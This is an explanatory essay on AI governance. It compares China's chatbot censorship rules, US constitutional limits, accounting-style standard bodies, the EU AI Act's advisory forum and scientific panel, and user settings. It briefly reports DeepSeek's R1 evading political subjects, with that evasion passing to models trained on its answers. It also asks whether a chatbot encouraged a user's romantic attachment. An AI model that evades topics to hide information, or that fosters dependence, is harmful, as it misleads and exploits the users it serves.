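China's government regulates the chatbots that the public uses, not only those that the state buys. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibit content that incites people to overturn the socialist system or harms the nation's image. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. If the service produces illegal content,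 the provider must stop it, report it, and correct the model, for instance by further training. Inspectors can demand an explanation of the training data and how workers labeled it.

A national standard has added detail since November 2025. According to Lingua Sinica, a newsletter on Chinese media, it requires asking each model at least 2,000 questions covering 31 security risks, some of which only the Communist Party considers risks. *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of the standard by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, comes with a note that the stricter measures may be hard to enforce because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace models quickly.

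The political rules seem to work. *Controlling information in the age of AI* asked three Chinese chatbots the same questions and found that all kept strictly to official narratives. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, evaded political subjects across languages, and that this behavior carried over to other models trained on its answers. This suggests that the censorship is partly in the model itself, not just in a filter on DeepSeek's servers.

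Chinese regulators were still enforcing AI rules in September 2026, when Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that they had removed more than 5.6 million pieces of content and that the operators of the largest chatbots had tightened their review of training data and answers. These are the regulator's own figures, relayed by the state news agency. The campaign's stated targets include impersonation, false information and harm to minors, so the total does not measure political censorship.

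A citizens' assembly might well choose rules like China's limits on emotional dependence. But a government that can change every chatbot within months to protect lonely users could use the same power to protect itself. The GSA recognizes this risk from foreign governments, and its new clause requires vendors to disclose whether they have altered a model to meet another government's requirements, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

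### What American courts allow

The First Amendment would probably stop Congress from copying China's political rules. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws on social media, the Supreme Court's majority wrote that a government can't make private companies change the mix of opinions they present just because it wants a better balance. A law dictating how chatbots describe abortion would face the same objection. But the courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them that way at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

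The government has more freedom when it buys a model for its own use. But the Supreme Court held in 2013 that the government can't use funding conditions to control what recipients say outside the program it funds. Vague conditions are also risky. In October 2026, a federal judge in Maryland refused to block a separate order that bars contractors from "racially discriminatory DEI activities". Arnold & Porter's *DEI-Fined* (2026) reports that, according to the judge, the phrase might well have violated the First Amendment if the order had not defined it as intentional discrimination. The ruling concerns how contractors treat people rather than model outputs, but "unsolicited ideological content" is at least as vague.

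The best host therefore depends partly on the subject. A law against romantic role-play with minors has a reasonable chance of surviving in court, and it should cover every developer. A law on how models discuss immigration is much less likely to survive, but a company can voluntarily adopt an assembly's rule on the subject because the First Amendment restrains governments, not companies. Company hosting is most useful on the political subjects where government control would be most dangerous. However, a company's owner can also slant a model, and can do so without publishing an order.

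### Arrangements in between

A legislature could require every large developer to host a body without telling the body what to decide. American rules for experiments on people work this way. A university that runs such experiments with federal funding needs a review board with at least five members, including one who isn't a scientist and one with no other connection to the university. If the board rejects a study, university officials can't approve it. The university normally appoints the board, so a law on AI would need to have an outside organization run the lottery.

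Developers might challenge such a law. In 2024, a federal appeals court found that California probably couldn't make social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech, so even a duty to publish reasons might fail on political subjects. Congress may also be reluctant to pass the law. When the White House announced its voluntary accord with AI companies, the vice president praised the administration's preference for cooperation over regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

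Another option is an independent body that legislatures and companies both recognize. American companies follow accounting rules written by a private organization, the Financial Accounting Standards Board. A federal regulator recognizes the rules, and listed companies have paid for the board through a compulsory fee since 2002. An AI body could write rules that developers train their models on, and courts could accept compliance as evidence of reasonable care. Neither legislatures nor companies could easily close the body alone, but both could pressure it. During the financial crisis in 2009, members of Congress demanded looser rules on how banks value their assets, and the accounting board relaxed them within weeks.

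A parliament could also convene its own assembly to advise on AI law, as six committees of Britain's House of Commons did on climate change. But a one-off assembly can meet too late to influence a law. Belgium's government held a panel of 60 randomly selected residents on AI in early 2024, while it chaired the EU's Council of ministers, but negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act's main terms in December 2023. A permanent assembly could have advised them during the negotiations.

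| Host | Developers covered | How a rule reaches the model | Who can close the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Only that company, in all its markets | The company trains the model on it | The company |
| Companies, because a law requires it | All large developers in the territory | Each company trains its own model | The legislature, by repealing the law |
| Independent body recognized by both | Those that sign up or that the law covers | Companies adopt it, and regulators or courts take account of it | Its funders, or its own board |
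| Parliament's own assembly | All developers, if parliament passes a law | Parliament legislates, and companies comply | Parliament |

### The EU AI Act's advisory bodies

The AI Act set up two advisory bodies, and neither reserves seats for ordinary citizens.

The advisory forum represents stakeholders from industry, start-ups, civil society and universities. The European Commission appoints its members, who need recognized expertise in AI, for two-year terms that it can extend to four years. The forum meets at least twice a year and publishes an annual report. It can write nonbinding opinions and recommendations when the Commission or the board of member states asks for them. A consumer group on the forum can speak for chatbot users, but they have no say in who represents them.

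The scientific panel's members must be experts independent of AI developers. The panel has a stronger power, the "qualified alert". If it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can alert the Commission's AI Office. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model, require the developer to reduce the risk and, if necessary, fine the developer. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information the panel needs for its work. No company council described so far has comparable powers.

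Lay members would add little to the scientific panel's technical judgments, but somebody also has to decide which harms deserve attention. That includes deciding whether a chatbot that makes millions of people dependent on it is a public risk or a private matter. The Commission already convenes European Citizens' Panels, so it could regularly ask one to set priorities for the scientific panel to investigate.

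### Letting users choose

Some disputes need no collective decision, so neither a company nor a legislature needs to host a body to settle them. If 60 percent of users want a warm chatbot and 40 percent want a reserved one, a vote leaves 40 percent with a chatbot they dislike. A user setting gives both groups what they want and leaves no single rule for a government or an owner to capture. Much of OpenAI's Model Spec already consists of defaults that users can change, and people who want more control can run an open model. Even Trump's order lets a model express partisan judgments when the user asks for them.

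This argument is convincing for tone, humor and much of politics, but it fails when one person's choice of setting hurts someone else. A man can set up a model to write plausible lies about a teacher, and she has no setting that stops him. Job applicants and voters can't opt out of other people's chatbots either.

Users also choose only among the options that developers offer, and many never change the default. Downloading a model doesn't necessarily help. If DeepSeek trained its evasions into R1, someone who runs a private copy gets them too and would have to retrain the model to remove them.

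It can also be hard to tell whether a choice is really the user's own. Rzeczpospolita describes a 25-year-old doctoral student in China who gets around the new rules by connecting privately to Claude, which isn't officially available there. She calls it her virtual boyfriend and says it has made her less interested in finding a partner. She is an adult, and many people would say this is nobody else's business, but others would want to know whether the model encouraged her attachment.

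Leaving the choice to users still requires someone to decide which settings they may change. An adult might reasonably switch off a chatbot's reminders to take a break. It is less clear that they should be able to switch off the crisis line number, or that a 15-year-old should be able to switch off either.
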